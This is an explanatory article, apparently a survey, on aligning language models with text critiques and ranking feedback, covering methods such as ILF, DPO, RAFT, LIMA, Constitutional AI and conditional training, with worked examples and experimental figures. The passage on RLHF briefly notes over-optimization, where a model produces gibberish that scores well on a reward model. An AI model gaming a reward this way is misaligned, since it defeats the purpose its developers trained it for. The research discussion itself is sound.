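# Text feedback and ranking feedback in the supervised alignment of language models

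## What are text feedback and ranking feedback, and what makes the training supervised?

Text feedback and ranking feedback are two ways people judge a language model's answers. In text feedback, a person describes in words what is good or bad about an answer. In ranking feedback, a person marks which of several answers is better. Developers use these judgements to align the model, which means training it further so that it behaves as people want. The model needs this further training because it was first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of human writing, errors included. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a useful model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

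Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a notice that the town library will close for repairs on 3 March and reopen in May. The model produces summary A: "The library closes for repairs on 13 March and reopens in May." An annotator gives text feedback by writing a critique: "The closing date is wrong; the notice gives 3 March." A refiner, which may be a person or another model, uses the critique to revise summary A: "The library closes for repairs on 3 March and reopens in May." The model has also produced summary B, "The library closes for repairs on 3 March", and the annotator gives ranking feedback by marking B as better than A. B has the right date but leaves out the reopening, and the ranking records only that the annotator preferred B.

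Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected this kind of data for 5,000 Reddit posts. A model wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator marked the better of two of them, wrote a critique of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary. The critique had to address the most important shortcoming, which could be in coverage, factual accuracy (such as a wrong date), coherence or something else. In the library example, unlike in their data, the critiqued summary is also one of the two compared, which makes the two kinds of feedback easier to contrast.

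### Probabilities, losses and win rates

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the response already written, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

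Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A program generates a response by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield summary A on one run and summary B on the next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to make a target response $y$ to a prompt $x$ more probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the training examples. Suppose that after "The library closes for repairs on" the model gives probability 0.6 to "13", 0.3 to "3" and 0.1 to everything else. If the target is the revision, which has "3", the date contributes $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the loss, and raising the probability of "3" to 0.8 reduces this to about 0.22. The loss contains no term for "13", whose probability falls only because the probabilities must sum to one.

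The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If training moves the three probabilities above from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.61. The order of the arguments matters, and alignment research uses both orders. When the first argument is an ideal distribution $p^*$ of good responses, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| \pi_\theta)$ is the sum of the cross-entropy and a term that does not depend on $\theta$. Minimising it is therefore the same as supervised learning on samples from $p^*$, as Scheurer and colleagues point out. When the first argument is the model itself, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is used to keep the model close to a frozen starting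 model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain the choice of this order in *RAFT*: the divergence grows large when the new model favours a response that the starting model would almost never produce.

To find out whether training has helped, researchers usually show judges two systems' responses to the same prompt and count how often they prefer each system's. That share is the win rate, and it depends on how ties are counted. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a figure of 43% for its model against GPT-4, but this includes ties as well as wins. Judges also disagree with one another. Crowd workers in that study agreed 82% of the time on 50 shared examples, with half credit where only one of the two called a tie. A survey preprint, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), notes that a general win rate can also miss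 progress on the specific quality the training was meant to improve. A model that has learned to copy dates correctly may win no more often than before if the judges mostly respond to style.

### Reinforcement learning and the supervised alternative

The supervised methods were meant to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually starts with SFT on good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers fit a reward model $r$, which scores any response so as to predict those preferences. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), lets the model generate responses and adjusts it to maximise the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty,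 the model may produce gibberish that happens to score well, which Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) call over-optimization in *Large Language Model Alignment*. Their two reasons for doing without RLHF are that the reward model can misrepresent what people want and that the optimisation is intricate and usually unstable. PPO also needs a lot of memory. Dong and colleagues count four models that it typically holds in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic network, which PPO also trains.

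A supervised method starts each round of training with a fixed set of texts and labels, and its loss is a differentiable function of the probabilities that the model gives to those texts. SFT works this way, and so does direct preference optimization (DPO), a contrastive loss on ranked pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a simple classification loss with no need for sampling during fine-tuning. RLHF instead maximises an average over responses that the model produces during training. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the algorithm cannot differentiate that average directly and has to sample responses, score them and adjust the model. Several supervised methods also generate fresh responses from the model, but only between rounds. Shen and colleagues expected supervised methods to be simpler but to generalise less well to unfamiliar data, though they offered no measurements.

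### Where the two-way split comes from

The division into text feedback and ranking feedback comes from the same survey. Shen and colleagues first set aside methods for tasks too hard for humans to judge unaided. They divided the rest into reinforcement learning and supervised learning, then divided the supervised methods by the signal they use. In *How Far Are We From AGI*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) adopted the split, crediting the survey, and added newer methods to both categories.

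The 2023 survey lists five methods under text feedback. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), from Scheurer and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on revisions, and Chain of Hindsight trains on responses paired with feedback about them. Stable alignment gets its ratings, comments and revisions from a simulated society of language-model agents. The other two methods are RAFT and LIMA.

Seven methods fall under ranking feedback. DPO trains on pairs of responses, and preference ranking optimization (PRO) extends the idea to longer rankings. RRHF penalises a model when its probabilities rank responses differently from a reward function, while sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) adjusts the probabilities of whole responses by comparing them with a reference answer. CRINGE trains against examples of what a model should not write. The last two, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Schick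 and colleagues, reduce toxic language by lowering the probability of suspect words.

Several of these methods fit poorly under their heading, most clearly RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In each round, the model generates $K$ responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT trains the model on the best one. Nobody writes a critique. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the reward model had learned from human comparisons, using a dataset of 112,000 training prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The human contribution to RAFT is therefore ranking feedback, and only the loss resembles that of the text-feedback methods. RAFT also keeps the reward model, one of the two things supervised methods were supposed to remove. It does avoid the unstable optimisation, and it needs much less memory because generation, scoring and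 fine-tuning can run one after another with a single model loaded.

LIMA fits poorly for a different reason, which is that it was trained on example responses without any feedback. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good responses: 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 were written by the researchers, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its original training and alignment only teaches it which style to answer in. On 300 test prompts, judges found LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The comparison used systems from April 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it still gives research on feedback a baseline.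 If training on 1,000 good responses can produce this result, an improvement after training on revisions may come more from the quality of the revised text than from the critiques behind it.

A demonstration is not a reaction to a response, since its writer may never have seen anything the model produced. A category that includes demonstrations therefore cannot be used to isolate what critiques contribute. Placing LIMA among text-based methods is still defensible, because Shen and colleagues describe these methods as an extension of SFT that turns human intentions into text, and a demonstration is text that expresses an intention. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* also counts demonstrations as linguistic feedback, of a "prescriptive" kind, alongside "descriptive" comments.

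Some methods classed under ranking feedback also fit the category poorly. As the survey describes them, the methods of Xu and of Schick change the choice of words during generation and do not train the model on a ranking. Stable alignment, classed under text feedback, adds a contrastive loss based on ratings. Feng and colleagues later placed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) under ranking feedback, although it needs only single responses labelled good or bad. More recent surveys group methods differently. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback's language they keep, from those that keep the full critique in the training text to those that reduce a judgement to a preference between two responses.

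From here on, text feedback means a critique of a particular response, together with any revision based on it. Ranking feedback means a comparison or ranking of two or more responses to the same prompt. Neither term includes demonstrations written from scratch, numerical ratings, or single good-or-bad labels.

### What the annotator supplies and what the loss does

In this narrower sense, developers still have to choose a loss for either kind of feedback. The loss can train the model to imitate a good response, as SFT does, or contrast a good response with a worse one. The two kinds of feedback and two kinds of loss give four combinations, filled in here with the library summaries.

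| What the annotator supplies | Loss imitates a good response | Loss contrasts a better response with a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Words: a critique that leads to a revision | **Revision imitated.** Raise the probability of the corrected summary. | **Revision contrasted with the original.** Raise the corrected summary relative to summary A. |
| A comparison or ranking | **Preferred response imitated.** Raise the probability of summary B. | **Ranked pair contrasted.** Raise summary B relative to summary A. |

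ILF belongs in the top left cell and DPO in the bottom right, and the survey's two headings fit these methods well, but the other two cells are easy to overlook. The bottom left cell includes imitating the preferred response, which is a routine preparatory step. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on the chosen responses before RAFT began, and Rafailov and colleagues do the same to obtain a reference model when none is available. RAFT also belongs in this cell, with a reward model selecting the responses. For the top right cell, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that edits and rewrites can in principle become binary preferences, with the revision as the winner. In the library example, the original and its revision would differ only in the date. Summary B differs from summary A in the date and also omits the reopening, so training the model to prefer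 B over A also pushes it towards leaving the reopening out.

Some methods fit more than one category. RRHF combines a ranking loss, which contrasts responses, with a cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring response. Chain of Hindsight also uses imitation, but it includes the feedback in the training text.

Published comparisons often vary both the annotators' signal and the way it is used. Scheurer and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on revisions with a system that learned from comparisons. The second system did not fine-tune its summariser on the comparisons, but used a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries that the summariser had generated. The two systems therefore differed in the annotators' signal, its use, the underlying model and the computation spent on each answer. LIMA's result against DaVinci003 has the same defect, because LIMA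 used demonstrations and SFT, DaVinci003 used comparisons and reinforcement learning, and the two models had different origins. A difference in win rate between such systems cannot show whether models learn more from text feedback than from rankings. An experiment that could show this would stay within one column of the table, keep the same starting model and loss, and change only what the annotators supply.

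## How does a model learn from a revised answer?

The most direct way to train on critiques is to fine-tune the model on the revisions they lead to, as imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) does. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using 100 critiques they had written themselves. A year later, Scheurer and colleagues generalised the procedure, derived it mathematically and tested it on the 5,000 Reddit posts with annotators' critiques.

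### The steps of ILF

A round of ILF has five steps, shown here with the library notice:

1. The model generates an original response, such as summary A with its wrong closing date.
2. An annotator writes a critique that points out the error.
3. A refiner receives the prompt, the original response and the critique, and generates several revisions.
4. A scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the critique.
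5. SFT trains the model to give the selected revision in response to the original prompt. Neither summary A nor the critique appears in this training example.

Developers can then collect critiques of the new model's responses and start again, although the main experiments of 2023 ran a single round.

The selection step changed between the two papers. In 2022 the researchers generated 20 revisions per post and chose the one whose embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning) was closest to that of the critique. This works when the critique describes the ideal text and so resembles a good revision, as with "Mention the reopening in May", but not when it only says "the date is wrong". On the more varied critiques of paid annotators, the rule did no better than a random pick, winning 48.3% of the time. The 2023 method generates five revisions and uses a language model to judge whether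 each one incorporates the critique. Each revision's score is the model's probability of answering "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question. The highest-scoring revision beat a random one 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. Choosing the longest revision won 65.0% of the time, evidently because the judges liked fuller summaries, but that rule is specific to summarisation.

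The experiments also departed from the algorithm by fine-tuning a different model from the one that wrote the original summaries and the revisions. Those came from FeedME, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune, so the researchers fine-tuned the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. The critiques therefore addressed FeedME's mistakes rather than GPT-3's, and GPT-3 partly learned to write like FeedME.

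### From an ideal distribution to ordinary fine-tuning

The derivation starts from an ideal distribution of responses, in which better responses are more probable:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x, y))$$

$R$ measures quality, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours high-quality texts. At $\beta = 0$ every text is equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows, probability concentrates on the best ones. This $\beta$ is not the RLHF penalty weight. The aim is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| \pi_\theta)$, which amounts to SFT on samples from $p^*$.

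Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from an easier distribution $q$ and weighting each sample by $p^*/q$, which corrects for texts that $q$ produces too often or too rarely. In ILF, $q$ is the whole chain of original response $y_0$, critique $f$ and revision $y'$, with $\pi_\psi$ standing for the refiner:

$$q(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_\psi(y' \mid x, y_0, f)$$

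With $N$ revisions of one response, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{q(y'_i \mid x)}$$

where the weights for each prompt sum to one. The refinement process can produce samples from $q$ but gives no usable value for $q(y'_i \mid x)$, so Scheurer and colleagues assume that it is the same for every revision. The weights then depend on the scores alone. Suppose three revisions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, at $\beta = 10$ they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and at $\beta = 100$ the best revision has a weight above 0.9999. Taking $\beta$ to infinity leaves only the highest-scoring revision:

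$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y'_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss. Each approximation on the way to it gives something up.

Sampling from the refiner restricts training to what the refiner writes. Weighting the samples can correct the frequency of a sampled text, but it cannot add one that was never sampled. If the refiner fixes the date but never mentions where readers can return books, no weighting will put that information into the training data.

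Treating $q$ as constant drops the correction for the refiner's tendency to produce some revisions more often than others. The 2023 paper defends this by arguing that good human feedback makes all the samples equally good. That is an odd defence, because equally good samples can still differ in probability, and there would be no reason to select among them. But the assumption matters less than it seems to. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the exponential outweighs any finite difference in $q$, so the same revision is selected whether or not $q$ is constant. The refiner's tendencies still determine which candidates are available.

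As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the target distribution of Scheurer and colleagues puts all its probability on the top response. This removes the diversity of good responses that they present as an advantage over reinforcement learning, which optimizes for the single best policy. The limit also discards the size of the scores. Because the weights sum to one for each prompt, the best of five bad revisions counts as much in training as the best of five excellent ones.

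Finally, because nobody knows the true quality of a summary, $R$ is replaced by the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the revision incorporates the critique. A revision that corrects the date but drops the reopening could therefore score well and still be a worse summary.

### What the critique adds to a revision

All of this depends on a refiner that does what a critique asks. Scheurer and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and instructed GPT-3 models of several sizes to remove up to three specified ones. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, reproduced the target sentence exactly in 38.5% of cases. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in 8.2%, and the smaller ones in less than 2%. Instruction tuning did not help, as the tuned models of the two largest sizes scored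 35.8% and 6.0%. Exact matching is a strict criterion because a single stray change counts as failure, but the gap between sizes was large enough that the researchers used only 175-billion-parameter models for summarisation.

People compared the revisions with the original summaries and separately checked whether each revision addressed the main point of the critique. In a control, FeedME rewrote the summary without receiving the critique.

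| How the revision was made | Preferred to the original summary | Main point of the critique fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique, one of five picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five selected | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The selected revisions' win rate was 19.1 points above an even split. Merely asking for an improvement (the first row) accounts for 9.4 of those points, the critique added 4.5, and the selection added 5.2. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so if the rates are independent, the critique's gain is only about one and a half standard errors. The evidence that critiques made the summaries better overall is therefore thin.

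The evidence that critiques changed what the refiner fixed is much stronger. The share of revisions that repaired the main fault rose from 30.8% without critiques to 49.6% with them, a difference of about six standard errors on the same assumption. The further rise to 57.4% came from the selection step, which uses the critique a second time and was absent from the control. Rewriting alone seems to add some general polish and sometimes repair the main fault, by luck or by the model's own judgement, but a critique that names the fault makes its repair much more likely. Even with selection, the refiner did less well than annotators writing a summary from scratch, who addressed the same point 74.0% of the time.

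In the earlier experiment, from 2022, Scheurer and colleagues found a much larger contrast. Of the selected revisions made with a critique, 72.0% incorporated at least one of its points, compared with 15.0% of those made without it. The researchers had written the critiques themselves and often stated what the summary should include, which is close to dictating the revision. A critique evidently adds more when it contains more of the answer.

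Better revisions matter for alignment only if training on them produces a better model. After fine-tuning on 5,000 revisions (ILF), GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on FeedME's uncorrected summaries gave 27.3%. FeedME itself scored 22.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over either form of fine-tuning is modest. Using a comparison-trained reward model to pick among 64 summaries beat all of these methods but took more compute per answer. The comparison also doesn't include a model fine-tuned on revisions made without critiques. Such revisions already beat the original summaries, so some of ILF's 4-point gain over training on uncorrected summaries may not come from the annotators' critiques.

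### Constitutional AI before reinforcement learning

If a model can improve a response without a human critique, developers may not need an annotator. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from the AI company Anthropic that does this for harmful content. The researchers began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with dangerous requests. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model in writing to identify how its response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model points out the invasion of privacy and, given a second instruction, rewrites its response to advise against the plan and mention possible legal trouble.

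The researchers wrote 16 of these pairs of instructions, each pair forming a principle. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, they ran four rounds of critique and revision, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. Unlike ILF, this method has no selection step, so poor revisions stay in the data. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained on the helpful model's own responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

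Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation, before any reinforcement learning against the principles. At 52 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained one, a weak baseline. It was less harmful than the helpful-only RLHF model but also less helpful. A second RLHF model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, was more helpful and less harmful than the fine-tuned model. Supervised training on revisions thus achieved part of the reduction in harm without human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues intended it mainly as a starting point for a reinforcement-learning stage, which made the model much less harmful. The supervised stage also depended on reinforcement learning, since the model that wrote the critiques and revisions had been trained with RLHF.

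They also tested whether the critiques were needed. When they requested a revision without a critique, small models produced more harmful revisions than they did with one, while large models showed hardly any difference. Many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original responses. The test without critiques resembles the summarisation control, except that the request still told the model to remove harmful or illegal content, without identifying what was wrong with the particular response. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

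### Revising programs

Programs, unlike summaries and harmless replies, can be tested objectively for correctness. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to basic Python exercises, each with three unit tests that run a program and check its output. These tests replaced the scoring function. A revision scores 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, and an exercise with no passing revision drops out of the training data. This avoids a problem in the summarisation version, where the best revision counts fully in training even if all the revisions are bad.

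The model, CodeGen-Mono, had 6.1 billion parameters. On exercises it had failed in all 30 attempts, it produced a working revision 2.0% of the time when given a critique and one worked example. This fell to 0.4% when the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each came from another exercise, which shows that the model was making some use of them. Because it succeeded so rarely, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy as a refiner, using 44 failed programs with human critiques and corrections. The refiner's revisions worked 19% of the time, and it solved 61% of a further 128 exercises at least once in 30 tries. This gave the researchers 78 correct revisions, one per exercise, to train the original model on.

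Training on those 78 examples raised the share of test exercises that a single generated program solved from 26% to 36%. Training on human-corrected programs for the same exercises gave 33%, and training on the dataset's official solutions gave 22%, below the original model's 26%. The test set had only about 100 exercises, so the 3-point lead over human corrections amounts to roughly three exercises. The poor result from the official solutions is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that more of these solutions than of the revisions were highly improbable under the original model, and suggest that revisions are easier to learn from because they stay close to what the model would have written. The summarisation experiments also support this explanation, since GPT-3 gave the revisions higher probability than the human summaries before any training on either. However, training on the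 revisions then moved the model further from its starting point than training on the human summaries did.

Training only on correct programs did not guarantee good results, however. When a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT series wrote both the critiques and the revisions, and the researchers again kept only programs that passed the tests, the trained model solved 19% or 25% of exercises, depending on the prompt. Many of the model's critiques were empty or irrelevant, but because the refiner changed along with the critic, we can't tell which caused the poor performance. The fine-tuned refiner also succeeded less often when critiques named more bugs.

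### How capable the refiner has to be

The 2023 conclusion that only a 175-billion-parameter model could revise reliably was based on the GPT-3 family and no longer holds for newer models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the word-removal task in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, and allowed up to eight revisions, each following an exact report of every remaining violation. On tasks that combined a required number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length, Llama 3.1 8B ended with a text that met every rule in 97.3% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 26.5%. These rates include first drafts that needed no revision, and the models had up to eight attempts at revision, while GPT-3 had one.

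Model size is a poor predictor of success within that range. Averaged over all three types of task, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, against 56.0% for Qwen3 32B and 72.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Better first drafts do not explain its advantage, because it finished 42 to 77 points ahead on length tasks when Jiang and colleagues gave it and three similar-sized or larger models the same drafts. However, it complied only 50.8% of the time when the rules required particular words in particular places.

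Such rules are easier to satisfy than a critique of an essay or a legal argument. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of about ten items, and counted a response as correct only if it satisfied every item. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4% to 15.9% after one revision and 30.1% after four when it was told which items it had failed. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 20.9% to 63.0% and then 89.5%. The figures after one revision are the relevant ones here, since ILF revises each response once. Neither model improved without feedback. The 2023 summaries, by contrast, improved when the model was simply asked to revise them, plausibly because general polish appeals to a judge comparing two summaries but does not satisfy a list of specific requirements. The checklist feedback was also ideal, since it named the items on which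 the response would be graded.

Small refiners have produced usable training data. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators mark the passages they disliked in responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had the same model rewrite those passages one at a time. They had to check the edits automatically and regenerate any sequence that changed too much at once. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found that self-critique markedly reduced harm in Llama-based models of about 8 billion parameters, but reduced it less in Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reproduced the Constitutional AI workflow with Llama 3-8B, using DPO in the final stage. Successful attacks fell by 40.8% and helpfulness scores by 9.8%, but the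 final model showed signs of collapse, which Zhang attributes to the poor quality of a small model's own outputs.

Other results suggest that models of this size often revise poorly. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained one model to write feedback and another to edit responses using that feedback. A pair of 8-billion-parameter models generally failed to improve responses and often made them worse, while a pair of 70-billion-parameter models improved them on nearly every measure. Because both models in the failing pair were smaller, poor feedback, poor editing or both may explain the failure. In preliminary translation experiments, *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found that models of around 3 billion parameters often could not follow revision instructions, and set a minimum of 7 billion.

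A refiner with about 8 billion parameters can suffice when the critique is specific and failed revisions are filtered out, though the choice of model family matters as much as size. ILF does not require the refiner to be the model in training, so a developer with access to a stronger model can use that instead.

### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect revision contains only part of what the annotator knew. ILF's final loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y'_{\text{best}} \mid x)$, includes the prompt and the revision, but not the original response $y_0$ or the critique $f$ that shaped the revision.

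Training on the revised answer still conveys some of the correction, because cross-entropy changes the model most where the target was improbable. In the earlier example, the model gave probability 0.3 to "3" and 0.6 to "13". A training step raises the underlying score of "3" in proportion to $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ and lowers that of "13" in proportion to 0.6. For words that the model would have written anyway, such as "library", the change is close to zero. A revision that differs from the model's own text in one word therefore concentrates training on that word, which may partly explain why CodeGen-Mono learned more from revisions than from the official solutions.

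But "13" loses probability only because the model currently favours it. The update would be the same if summary A had given the date as 30 March, or if an annotator had written the correct summary from scratch. The training example also doesn't contain the reason for the correction. The instruction "Copy the date from the notice" would apply to every notice, while the example raises the probability of "3" after this one. The model would have to learn any general habit of checking dates from many corrected summaries whose dates happen to match their sources.

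CH-Wang and colleagues found a case in which imitation did not improve the model. After SFT on 277 fully revised responses, its rating in human comparisons was 1377, against 1383 before training. Training on the same revisions with a contrastive loss that also included the original responses raised the rating to 1612. The experiment is too small to show that imitation fails in general, and Chen and colleagues got a clear gain from imitation with 78 examples. In both experiments, though, SFT used only the corrected text, without the original mistake or the annotator's explanation of it.

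## How does a model learn from the critique itself?

A model can learn from a critique in several ways. It can learn to write the critique after the response, or read the critique in the prompt while learning to produce the response. Developers can also measure how the critique changes the model's probability for each token and train on that difference. Most of these methods don't require a revised response, so they don't need a refiner.

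### Predicting the critique

In critique prediction, the model learns to continue a response with what an annotator wrote about it. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, trace the idea to Weston's work on dialogue in 2016. In their version the model trains on the response $y$ and the critique $f$ together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{Q}\log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, y)$$

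$T$ and $Q$ are the numbers of tokens in the response and the critique. In the library example, the training text is the notice, then summary A, then the critique "The closing date is wrong; the notice gives 3 March." A model has to compare each summary with its notice to predict such critiques reliably. The hope is that a model that can spot wrong dates will also write fewer of them.

The loss doesn't guarantee this. Xu and colleagues point out that the critique comes after the response, so learning to write critiques doesn't necessarily improve the responses. The first term of the loss is a bigger problem because it raises the probability of summary A, including its wrong date.

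Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, revived the idea under the name feedback modelling and dropped that first term. They treat the response as given and train only on the critique:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, y)$$

Reinforcement learning improves the responses themselves. The model attempts a problem, receives a critique, tries again, and earns a reward for each correct attempt. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The training objective also includes the critique loss, with its own weight.

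In the experiments, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques and Llama 3.1 8B learned from them. At test time, Llama had one attempt and no critique. It solved 88.0% of Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, while a control model trained with the same two-attempt reinforcement learning but no critique loss solved 35.2%. The difference was much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where the scores were 56.7% and 52.3%. The control model also saw critiques during training, in the prompt for its second attempt, but they did little to improve its first attempts on these tasks.

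Song and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that a weak model rarely earns a reward. If it succeeds on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts, estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. Llama solved 5.8% of the puzzles before training, so it would need about 17 attempts. A critique of a failed attempt provides a target for every word from the start, and learning to predict it can improve internal representations that the model also uses to write responses. The analysis assumes a much simpler model than Llama and a fixed set of responses, so it shows how the loss could help but doesn't establish that this is why it did.

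### Putting the feedback in the prompt

Conditional training moves the feedback from the end of the sequence to the beginning. The model reads the prompt and the feedback, and learns to produce the response that earned it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)$$

For summary A, this means the model learns to write a wrong date after a remark that the date is wrong. The aim is for the model to associate the error with the remark. At test time, the developer replaces the critique with praise, and the model should produce a response that fits the praise.

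*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) applies this to two or more responses at once. A training sequence for the library notice would contain "Bad", summary A, "Good" and summary B, in that order. The loss covers only the response tokens, not the feedback words. The model can see one response while predicting the next and might simply learn to copy, so Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens. At test time the prompt includes "Good", and the model writes the response that should follow.

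The feedback in these sequences is written as text, but it contains only the ordinal information in the original comparisons. Liu and colleagues took three datasets of human preferences, including 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions, and inserted the responses into templates. One template labels the responses "a good summary" and "a worse summary", and another labels them "a bad answer" and "a good answer". The templates were chosen at random, so the choice of template adds no information about the responses. A reader of the finished sequence could tell that the annotator preferred B to A, but not whether the date, the length or something else decided it.

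Liu and colleagues note that people could write open-ended comments instead, but they did not test this. Human judges comparing summaries preferred those from Chain of Hindsight 45.3% of the time and those from an RLHF model 30.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. This result supports Chain of Hindsight as a way to train on rankings, but it is not evidence about whether critiques help.

Alignment with textual feedback (ALT), described in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), uses finer labels. It repeats three steps: the model generates responses, a feedback provider labels them, and conditional training links each response to its label. From the second round on, the model generates responses with the best label in the prompt. To reduce toxic language, the researchers sorted a classifier's scores into five bands, named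 from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". For dialogue, GPT-3.5 chose one of four phrases, such as "Harmless and very helpful". These labels grade a response instead of only comparing it with another, but they still can't identify a particular mistake.

ALT produced no detectable improvement when GPT-3.5 wrote unrestricted critiques of summaries. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that the critiques were too inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary.

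The mathematics of conditional training suggests another possible reason. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derive the distribution that it approaches, which they call the feedback-conditional policy. Suppose the reference model writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and an annotator then writes feedback $f$ with probability $p(f \mid x, y)$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal conditional model is

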